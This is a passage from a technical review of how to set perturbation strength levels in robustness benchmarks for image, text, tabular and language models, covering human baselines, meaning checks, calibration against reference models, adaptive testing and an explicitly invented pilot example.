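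Full coverage isn't always an advantage, because the average weights every part of the scale equally. The weakest edits barely affect any model, and beyond the turning point most people fail too. Shen and colleagues suggest that designers could change the weights, for example by emphasizing heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic.

### Corruptions that can share human data

Measuring people's accuracy separately for each corruption is expensive. Shen and colleagues found two groups of corruptions in which the human accuracy curves were so similar that data from one corruption could be used for the others in its group. The first group contains Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise. The second contains five kinds of blur, including glass blur and defocus blur, but not motion blur. A designer would need seven experiments instead of 14, one for each group and one for each of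 the other five corruptions.

Two curves counted as similar if their 83 percent confidence intervals overlapped. An overlap means there was no clear difference in this experiment, but a larger experiment might still show one.

A quick test can also identify corruptions that might share human data. People look at pairs of corrupted pictures and say whether both have the same type of corruption. If they do no better than chance, the designer reuses the data from one corruption for the other. Shen and colleagues estimate that the test takes about 5 minutes, compared with more than 5 hours for a full experiment. It can miss corruptions that look different but are equally hard.

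When testing models, results for one corruption can't replace results for another. Most of the models performed better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, mainly at visual changes above 0.8, although people responded to both in much the same way.

### Checking whether text edits preserve meaning

The share of text edits that fail a check of their meaning ranges from almost none to nearly nine in ten. At the low end, Romanou and colleagues used an AI judge to check edits and found that almost none had lost information needed to answer. To compare the judge with people, they also had three experts label samples of the riskiest edits.

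In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), three annotators reviewed edited mathematics questions that had apparently caused a model to fail. They counted an item as invalid if the edit had changed the question's meaning or answer, or if the model's answer was right. Of the 150 items that one AI checker had approved, 2 percent were invalid, compared with 9.3 percent of those approved by another.

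Failures are much more common among adversarial edits to text classifiers' inputs. For *TCAB* (2022), a collection of such attacks, five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 edited texts. About 19 percent of the texts from abuse datasets and 48 to 52 percent of those from sentiment datasets no longer had their original label. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), human reviewers found that only 11 percent of the adversarial texts kept their meaning. One edit turned "professional athlete" into "professional maid".

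The method of choosing edits explains at least part of this range. An attacker keeps trying edits until the model changes its answer, and an edit that changes the text's meaning can do that. Strength probably matters too. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reviewed 381 edited programming tasks and found that the more aggressive edits sometimes made the text less coherent, while milder ones generally kept its meaning, but it gives no percentages.

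The result also depends on what reviewers are asked. The *TCAB* workers judged only the label, while the *OpenFact* reviewers judged the whole meaning. The label is what matters for a same-output test. For example, changing an athlete into a maid makes a sentence false but may not change whether it is abusive.

In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), judges compared original and edited sentences, scoring each pair 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar. The average score was 0.91 on one dataset and 0.86 on another. An average of 0.91 could mean that 9 percent of the pairs were dissimilar or that 18 percent were ambiguous. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) warns that people who compare two long texts that differ by only a few words tend to overlook the details and call the texts similar.

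*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether an edit preserves the meaning of the text, and accepting the edit if the average rating is at least 4. Designers should also look at the individual ratings, since ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 average 4.

When a perturbation is meant to change the correct output, the benchmark needs to check that it does. *FaithformBench* (2026) used a language model to alter 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning, with the aim of making them invalid. AI judges found that 97.8 percent of the edits made the step invalid, and human annotators agreed with one of the judges on 210 of 219 items.

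*RefusalBench* (2025) defines its strength levels by how a careful model should respond. The model should answer the question at low strength and refuse at medium and high strength, so the task limit lies between low and medium. One expert audited 180 edits for each of its benchmarks, all of which had passed automatic checks. With only one expert, the audit could not measure how often people disagree about borderline cases.

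### Setting strength from conditions in use

Designers can base strength levels on measurements from everyday use. For speech, a common scale is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the background noise, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. Suppose a company's customer calls have a median ratio of 15 decibels, and the noisiest tenth fall below 5. A designer could add noise to clean recordings until they reach 15 decibels for a typical call and 5 for a bad one. Designers could also set levels from counts of typing errors in real messages or records of visibility in fog. Readers would then know how often users face each level, which they can't tell from ImageNet-C's severity levels of 1 to 5.

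Both the type and the strength of a disturbance have to be realistic, since models can respond differently to two kinds of noise that affect people equally. Hu and colleagues used a checklist of hazards for computer vision, such as a camera losing focus, to help choose their edits. Of the 50 available edits, 45 matched a hazard on the list. They then used the human experiment to find how strong each chosen edit could be.

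Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, calculate strength from the dataset itself. Their method is for tables of data, such as a bank's customer records. The basic version adds this amount to variable j:

Δx = ε × b × σⱼ

Here σⱼ is the variable's standard deviation, and b is the budget, the strength the designer chooses. The term ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn so that related variables tend to change together.

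This adds equally large noise for every customer, although a change that is minor among large bills would be huge among small ones. The adaptive version therefore sorts each variable's values into bins with equal numbers of customers, measures the standard deviation within each bin and smooths the results across neighbouring bins. If s is the smoothed spread in a customer's bin and s_max is the largest spread in any bin, it replaces σⱼ with

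σⱼ × s / min(s_max, σⱼ)

Suppose credit card bills have an overall standard deviation of 60,000 dollars, with a spread of 3,000 in a crowded bin and 100,000 in the sparsest one. With the noise level set at 5 percent, the basic version takes 5 percent of the overall standard deviation, so it adds noise with a standard deviation of 3,000 dollars to every bill. The adaptive version takes 5 percent of each bin's spread, which gives 150 dollars in the crowded bin and 5,000 in the sparsest.

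Prakash R and colleagues tested three models that predict whether credit card customers in Taiwan will default. At a budget of 5 percent for the numeric variables, the adaptive version of the perturbation changed the predictions about 70 percent less than the basic one. The same budget can therefore mean a much stronger edit in one version than in the other. The ranking of the models also depended on strength. A neural network was steadier than a set of decision trees at small budgets but lost that advantage as the budget grew.

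They recommend small budgets because a good model should respond when an important variable changes a lot. But the data determine only where the edits should be larger or smaller, and the designer still has to choose the budget. The spread between customers also doesn't measure error, since two neighbouring bills of 2,000 and 5,000 dollars may both be correct. A designer who wants to imitate recording errors would need repeated measurements of the same bill.

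### Predicting robustness to natural changes

Another way to check a benchmark against the real world is to see whether models that do well on it also do well on naturally different images. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measured how much accuracy each of 21 image classifiers lost on artificial corruptions and on five image collections, which included sketches, artworks and objects photographed from unusual angles.

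The average correlation was 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P, a related benchmark with subtle changes. The researchers then sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by whether training on one also helped with another. Benchmarks with three randomly chosen corruptions from each category had an average correlation of 0.748. Correlations fell when some categories had more corruptions than others.

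The improvement is modest. A correlation of 0.70 from 21 models has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, although the comparison is more precise than this interval suggests because every benchmark was tested on the same models. ImageNet-C was also the better predictor for two of the five collections. Its advantage was clear for ImageNet-V2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection process, and very slight for the objects photographed from unusual angles.

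Laugros and colleagues varied which corruptions a benchmark contained but not their strength. Their results therefore don't show whether weaker or stronger corruptions would better predict natural robustness, but a designer could find out by repeating the analysis at several strengths.

### When models and people have different limits

A perturbation strength that people can handle is a fair test of a system meant to replace them, but it may not be the best strength for comparing models. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the three best models were more accurate than people on Gaussian noise once the visual change exceeded 0.85, though mostly by small margins. At or below that level, people were more accurate. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may overtake people at weaker noise.

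A benchmark can use perturbations too strong for people to recognise the picture if the correct answer comes from the unedited version. A photograph of a car is still a photograph of a car under heavy noise, and a model that recognises it is using information that people missed. This doesn't work for edits that change the content, such as altering a handwritten digit so that people read it as a different number.

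Perturbation strengths taken from real-world data may be too mild to separate strong models. Romanou and colleagues report that typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by roughly 2 percent, and ranking strong models by drops that small requires a very large test set. To rank such models, a designer can use their measured results to choose strengths above everyday levels but below the limit taken from human observers.

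## Choosing strength from measured model behaviour

A designer can run a model on edited inputs, find where its accuracy starts to fall, and set the strength levels around that point. This changes which edits go into the test, which dividing scores by AlexNet's errors does not do. It also makes the levels depend on the model the designer ran.

### Raising strength until accuracy falls

Two years before their study of natural image collections, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, used a model to set the lower limit and people to set the upper one. Their reference model was ResNet-18, a small image classifier, which they trained to sort photographs into five kinds of animal. It got 83 percent of unedited images right. They scored robustness as accuracy on edited images divided by accuracy on unedited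 ones, and chose their edits as follows:

1. List the perturbations that occur in industrial settings. They started with 17.
2. Drop any that leave the reference model with more than 97 percent of its accuracy. This removed JPEG compression and quantisation (rounding colours to fewer values).
3. If training a model on one perturbation also protects it against another, keep only one of them. This left one kind of noise, one kind of blur and eight other edits.
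4. For each edit with adjustable strength, start very weak and increase the strength, testing the model at intervals. The lower limit is the strength at which accuracy starts to fall.
5. Keep increasing the strength until the image becomes visually disturbing to people. That is the upper limit.

For squares that hide part of the picture, the resulting range was 5 to 15 percent of the image size.

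The paper doesn't report how large a fall in accuracy counts, or how many people judged the images. The upper limit is closer to where an edit becomes annoying than to where people can no longer recognise the picture, so the range may leave out strongly edited pictures that people can still recognise.

Step 2 can discard an edit that was only too weak. In ImageNet-C, JPEG compression left ResNet-50 with about 70 percent of its original accuracy. Fine detail matters more in that test, which has 1,000 classes, than in a test with five kinds of animal, but heavier compression would probably have harmed ResNet-18 too. It is safer to find the upper limit first and drop only the edits that are still harmless at that strength.

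The choice of reference model can also determine which perturbations remain. Laugros and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on all ten of their perturbations. It kept 98 percent of its accuracy under contrast loss, translation and rotation, while the original model kept 87, 89 and 94 percent respectively. If this second model had been the reference, the 97 percent rule would have dropped all three.

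### Matching an older benchmark's average error

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, wanted to know whether training methods that do well on ImageNet-C also help with other kinds of corruption. If the new corruptions were simply stronger, every model would do worse and the question would remain open. They therefore held difficulty constant for a baseline model, a ResNet-50 with standard training, and searched for corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. The result was ImageNet-C-bar:

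1. Create 30 new corruptions at ten strengths each, all weak enough for people to interpret the image.
2. For each corruption, form several groups of five strengths. The baseline's errors within a group should be spread about as widely as they are over ImageNet-C's five levels.
3. Combine groups from ten different corruptions into a candidate benchmark. Keep it only if the baseline's average error is within 1 percent of its error on ImageNet-C.
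4. Sample 100,000 candidates and measure how much each differs from ImageNet-C, using the average change that each corruption makes to a network's internal representation of images.
5. Rank the corruptions by their contribution to that difference and take the top ten. Use the strengths that bring the baseline's error closest to its ImageNet-C value.

Without step 3, the search would probably have picked the strongest edits, because heavily distorted images tend to differ most from everything else.

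Here are the average errors for standard training and for four methods that alter the training images:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but was 4.2 points behind it on the new corruptions. The baseline's error was nearly the same on both sets, so stronger corruptions are unlikely to explain the gap. Mintun and colleagues fixed their selection rule before they looked at the results for the different training methods, so they could not have adjusted it to make a particular method look bad.

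They then tested five robust models that weren't used in the calibration and don't rely mainly on altered training images. These models' errors changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points. The match therefore held roughly for other models, but a 3-point mismatch could still reverse a close comparison.

Individual corruptions can still differ widely in difficulty when the average error is matched. The baseline's error ranged from 32 percent on the easiest new corruption to 85 percent on the hardest. The choice of corruptions can also change how much a method appears to help. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian beat standard training by 2.0 and 1.1 points on the full set, but without two of the ten corruptions their advantage would shrink to 0.1 and 0.2 points. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some corruptions for a final test, just as researchers hold back test images.

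### Matching image similarity at each level

Benchmark designers can also match strength levels without running a model. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) created corruptions that account for a scene's depth, so that fog thickens with distance and motion blur affects near objects more. They aligned their five levels with those of ImageNet-C using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. For example, if ordinary motion blur had an average SSIM of 0.7 at level 3, they would adjust level 3 of the 3D version until it had the same average.

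For corruptions with no counterpart in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues chose levels with a similar range of structural similarity (SSIM). Matching SSIM doesn't work for edits that move the camera or hide one object behind another, because these edits change the scene itself. For those, the researchers smoothly varied a parameter such as the camera angle.

As with the smoke and dust in *AegisBench*, matching the images doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. Kar and colleagues tested models on estimating the geometry of a scene. One standard network had an error of 8.15 on the ordinary corruptions and 7.08 on the 3D ones. Another network, trained on the ordinary corruptions, had errors of 5.78 and 5.94, so the 3D set was slightly harder for it. The two sets contain different corruptions, so this isn't a clean test of the matching, but it shows that which set is harder can depend on the model.

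An average can also hide a few ruined images. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) addressed this when generating training images in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. They plotted the distribution of SSIM at several strengths, chose one that gave varied but recognisable images, and then weakened any individual edit that was too severe. A benchmark designer could apply the same limit to each test image.

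### Searching combinations of edits

Real photographs can be dark, blurred and noisy at once. Four types of edit, each at six levels including zero, give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches these for combinations that lower a model's performance a lot while changing the input little.

They give each combination two scores, one for the loss of performance and one for similarity to the original. Suppose that one combination lowers accuracy by 10 points with an SSIM of 0.8, and another lowers it by 8 points with an SSIM of 0.7. The first does more damage with less change, so there is no reason to use the second. The combinations that no other combination beats in this way form the Pareto front. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm:

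1. Test 110 combinations at random.
2. Create new combinations by mixing the levels of existing ones and changing some of them slightly.
3. Rank the old and new combinations together, putting those that no other combination beats first.
4. Keep the best 110, favouring sparsely covered parts of the front, and repeat until the budget runs out.

To check the results, Arif and colleagues also tested all 1,296 combinations on each of four benchmarks of images, text and code. The fronts contained 12 to 30 combinations. TESTNAV had to test 36 to 89 percent of the combinations to find a whole front. It found the front earlier than three simpler searches in only three of eight comparisons, including both on images.

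A search that only maximised performance loss was worse at finding the front than trying combinations at random, because it kept choosing heavily damaged inputs. This is good evidence that a rule based on model failure needs a second measure to limit damage to the inputs.

The choice of similarity measure affects how many types of edit the combinations on the image front use. With SSIM, 9 of the 27 combinations used one type and 4 used three. With KID, which compares whole sets of images instead of individual pairs, 4 used one type and 14 used three.

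TESTNAV selects edit strengths for tests, but only from preset levels. The image levels come from ImageNet-C and are unevenly spaced. The search also returns a range of trade-offs, so the designer still has to choose among them. Each set of trade-offs is specific to one model. A leaderboard that used the combinations found for one image classifier would disadvantage that classifier, because the search chose them for how much they degraded its performance.

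### Edits that single out one model

*Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* (2026) shows how large this disadvantage can be. The researchers searched for small edits to multiple-choice questions that change one target model's answer but not those of several reference models. Across three targets (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B), the target's accuracy fell by 38 to 44 points. The reference models lost at most 4 points, and models not used in the search lost at most 10.

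The search selects individual edits, not strength levels, and is meant to show how much model comparisons depend on wording. But it also shows that a designer could make any of these three models look far more fragile than the others. Smaller experiments found edits that selectively improved one model's accuracy, so a designer could also make a favoured model look better.

If a search finds edits that lower accuracy by 40 points on the models used in the search but by only 10 points on other models, most of the effect is specific to the first group. A designer who sets strength levels from a pilot can check for the same problem by choosing the levels with some models and measuring the accuracy drop on others.

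Bias can also arise unintentionally. Manual inspection suggested that Qwen3.5-9B was more sensitive to crude substitutions that corrupt a question's key terms, while Gemma-3-12B was affected by near-synonyms and changes in formality or capitalisation. A designer who ran a pilot only on Gemma-3-12B might therefore treat mild rewording as a strong edit.

### Spacing levels by their effects

A method from image generation could help with unevenly spaced levels. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, adjust features such as a smile by adding a vector to the generator's representation of the text prompt. If the vector is too weak, nothing changes. If it is too strong, other parts of the picture change as well. Their elastic range search finds useful strengths in between:

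1. Estimate a maximum strength from example prompts and place several strengths evenly between zero and that maximum.
2. Generate an image at each strength and measure how different neighbouring images look, using an automatic measure of perceived similarity.
3. If the largest difference exceeds a limit, add a new strength halfway between those two neighbours.
4. Otherwise, shift the intermediate strengths to make the differences more equal.
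5. Stop when the strengths no longer move, then discard any whose image is too similar to the original or too different from it.

The search generates about 14 images on average and takes about 26 seconds. Ekin and Gandelsman use it only to control image generators, but a benchmark designer could use it to measure differences in accuracy instead of differences between images. If a strength of 2 lowered accuracy by 2 points and a strength of 4 lowered it by 15, the search would add a level at 3.

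This would take much more computation, because each new strength requires a run through a whole test set instead of a single image. Accuracy also varies by chance, so the search might keep moving levels in response to noise. A designer could prevent this by ignoring differences smaller than the noise floor.

### Adaptive testing of language models

Adaptive testing avoids choosing one set of levels for all models. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models in 2025 with Fluid Benchmarking, which they calibrated on 102 models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used results from more than 3,000 models to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. A new model then takes a test that adjusts to its answers:

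1. Assume that the model has average ability and ask the question closest to that level.
2. Update the ability estimate after each answer.
3. Find the five remaining questions with the most Fisher information at the estimated ability and ask one of them at random.
4. Stop once the estimate is precise enough, after at least 30 questions and at most 500.

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ability estimates from 41 questions differed by an average of 0.157 from estimates based on all 5,600. The ability scale runs from about −3 to 3.

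Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, extended Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They checked their rankings on ten models held out of calibration, over 70 to 100 random splits. Adaptive testing used at least 80 percent fewer questions to reach a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark, wherever that correlation was achievable.

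These methods choose among existing questions and have not been used to set edit strength. To adapt them, a designer could treat each question at each strength as a separate item. A model that correctly answers a question edited at strength 2 might next get a different question edited at strength 4. It should see each question at only one strength, so that its answers stay independent. This would take a lot of preparation, because 500 questions at five strengths make 2,500 items, and many models would first have to answer all of them.

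Spagliardi and colleagues also describe a rule for choosing a fixed set of questions, which would be easier to adapt. At each step, the rule adds the question that most reduces the total standard error of the ability estimates across the calibration models. A designer could add strength levels in the same way. In the earlier example, two fragile models have tolerances of 1 and 1.5, and two robust ones have tolerances of 5 and 5.5. If strengths 1 to 6 are available, with equal numbers of items at each, the rule picks 3 first, because that strength gives at least a little information about all four models, and then adds 1 and 5.

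A fixed set also makes comparisons easier. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, warns that results from adaptive tests are harder to compare and reproduce because models get different sequences of questions. It recommends keeping complete logs. It also notes that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from those used for calibration.

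Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy such differences cost on ARC, a set of science questions. With their strictest stopping rule, the results were:

| Models tested | Average error in ability | Average error in predicted accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.084 | 3.2 |
| A model family left out of the calibration | 0.091 | 4.4 |
| Models released after the calibration models | 0.126 | 4.4 |

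Leaving out a whole family did little harm to the ability estimates, but testing later models raised the error by half. The calibration models in that test all came out before May 2024, and all the models came from a single leaderboard, so these results don't show how well the calibration would work for the strongest models of late 2026.

### An invented pilot

The figures in this example are invented. A designer tries a new edit at six strengths on multiple-choice questions, using several models with similar accuracy on the unedited questions. The accuracy drop is the average over the models. Human reviewers judge whether the original answer is still correct. Answer entropy is the normalised entropy of each model's answers across the test, averaged over the models. The spread is the difference between the largest and smallest accuracy drop.

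| Strength | Accuracy drop (points) | Meaning kept | Answer entropy | Spread between models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 96% | 0.95 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 91% | 0.88 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 70% | 0.60 | 3 |
| 6 | 27 | 40% | 0.35 | 1 |

The designer estimates a noise floor of 1.5 points by running the unedited questions repeatedly, or by shuffling edited and unedited outputs as in Rauba and colleagues' test. The designer keeps a strength only if its accuracy drop exceeds the noise floor, at least 90 percent of its edits preserve meaning, and its answer entropy is at least 0.8. Strength 1 fails because its accuracy drop is too small, and strengths 5 and 6 fail both the meaning and entropy criteria. Strengths 2, 3 and 4 meet all three criteria.

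Different cut-offs would give different levels:

| Change to the rules | Surviving strengths |
|---|---|
| Noise floor of 2.5 points | 3, 4 |
| Spread must also exceed 1.5 points | 3, 4 |
| At least 95% of edits preserve meaning | 2, 3 |
| Entropy of at least 0.9 | 2, 3 |
| Entropy of at least 0.6 | 2, 3, 4 |
| At least 70% of edits preserve meaning | 2, 3, 4 |
| Both of the last two changes | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

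Strength 3 passes under every version of the rules, while strengths 2 and 4 are borderline. Relaxing only the entropy rule or only the meaning rule has no effect, because strength 5 still fails the other rule.

The measurements are uncertain too. If the reviewers checked 100 edits at strength 4 and found that 91 preserved the meaning, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 84 to 95 percent, so the designer couldn't be confident that this strength meets the 90 percent rule.

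A set of edits can pass as a whole and still contain enough faulty edits to distort the accuracy drop. At strength 2, reviewers rejected 2 percent of the edits and accuracy fell by 2 points. If every model answered those questions correctly before the edit and was marked wrong afterwards because the answer key was out of date, the faulty edits would explain the whole drop. At strength 4, they could explain up to 9 of the 15 points. The designer should therefore remove the faulty questions or correct their answers, then recalculate the drop before comparing it with the noise floor.

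To rank models, the designer might choose strength 4, where the spread is largest. But some of that spread is chance, and the largest of several noisy values tends to be one that chance has inflated. With new models and questions, the spread at strength 4 would probably be below 6 points. The designer can avoid this bias by using the pilot only to choose the levels and reporting results from models and questions that were not in it.

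### Cut-offs that decide the winner

A designer who has already seen the results can also choose cut-offs that favour a particular model. Suppose that two models in the pilot had these accuracy drops:

| Levels included | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Strength 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Strength 4 | 18 | 12 |
| Average of 2, 3 and 4 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Average of 2 and 3 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
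| Average of 3 and 4 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

The models are almost equally robust when all three strength levels are included. Two changes that would be easy to defend in a paper alter this result. Raising the minimum entropy to 0.9 removes strength 4 and makes model A look more robust. Raising the noise floor to 2.5 points removes strength 2 and makes model B look more robust.

The designer can guard against this by publishing the cut-offs before testing the models, much as Mintun and colleagues fixed their selection rule in advance. A fixed rule can still favour one model by chance, so the designer should also publish the results at all six strengths. The full curves would show that model A performs better on mild edits and model B on strong ones, which is more useful than either average, and would let readers apply their own cut-offs.

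### Levels that age

Levels chosen from model behaviour become outdated as models improve. Suppose a new generation of models tolerates one more step of strength, so its accuracy drop and answer entropy at each strength match the old generation's at the strength one step lower. Strength 2 then lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points, which no longer exceeds the noise floor. Strengths 3 and 4 still pass, with drops of 2 and 7 points.

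The new models would lose a useful 15 points at strength 5, but the designer still couldn't use that strength, because 30 percent of its edits change the meaning regardless of the model. If the models improved by the same amount again, only strength 4 would be usable, and after a third such improvement, no strength would be. Adding finer levels just above 4 would help only slightly, so the designer would need harder questions or a different type of edit.

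Ling and colleagues recommend testing shortened benchmarks on newly released models and refreshing them when they stop separating models well. The same policy would suit strength levels. Each set of levels needs a version number, and the old test files should remain available so that scores can be compared over time.

Running a few models on both versions of the benchmark would show how the scores relate. Li and colleagues do something similar when they calibrate questions in separate batches. They run the same models on every batch and use the results to put all the questions on one scale. For perturbation levels, the models run on both versions should range from fragile to robust, so that they don't all score near the floor or the ceiling.
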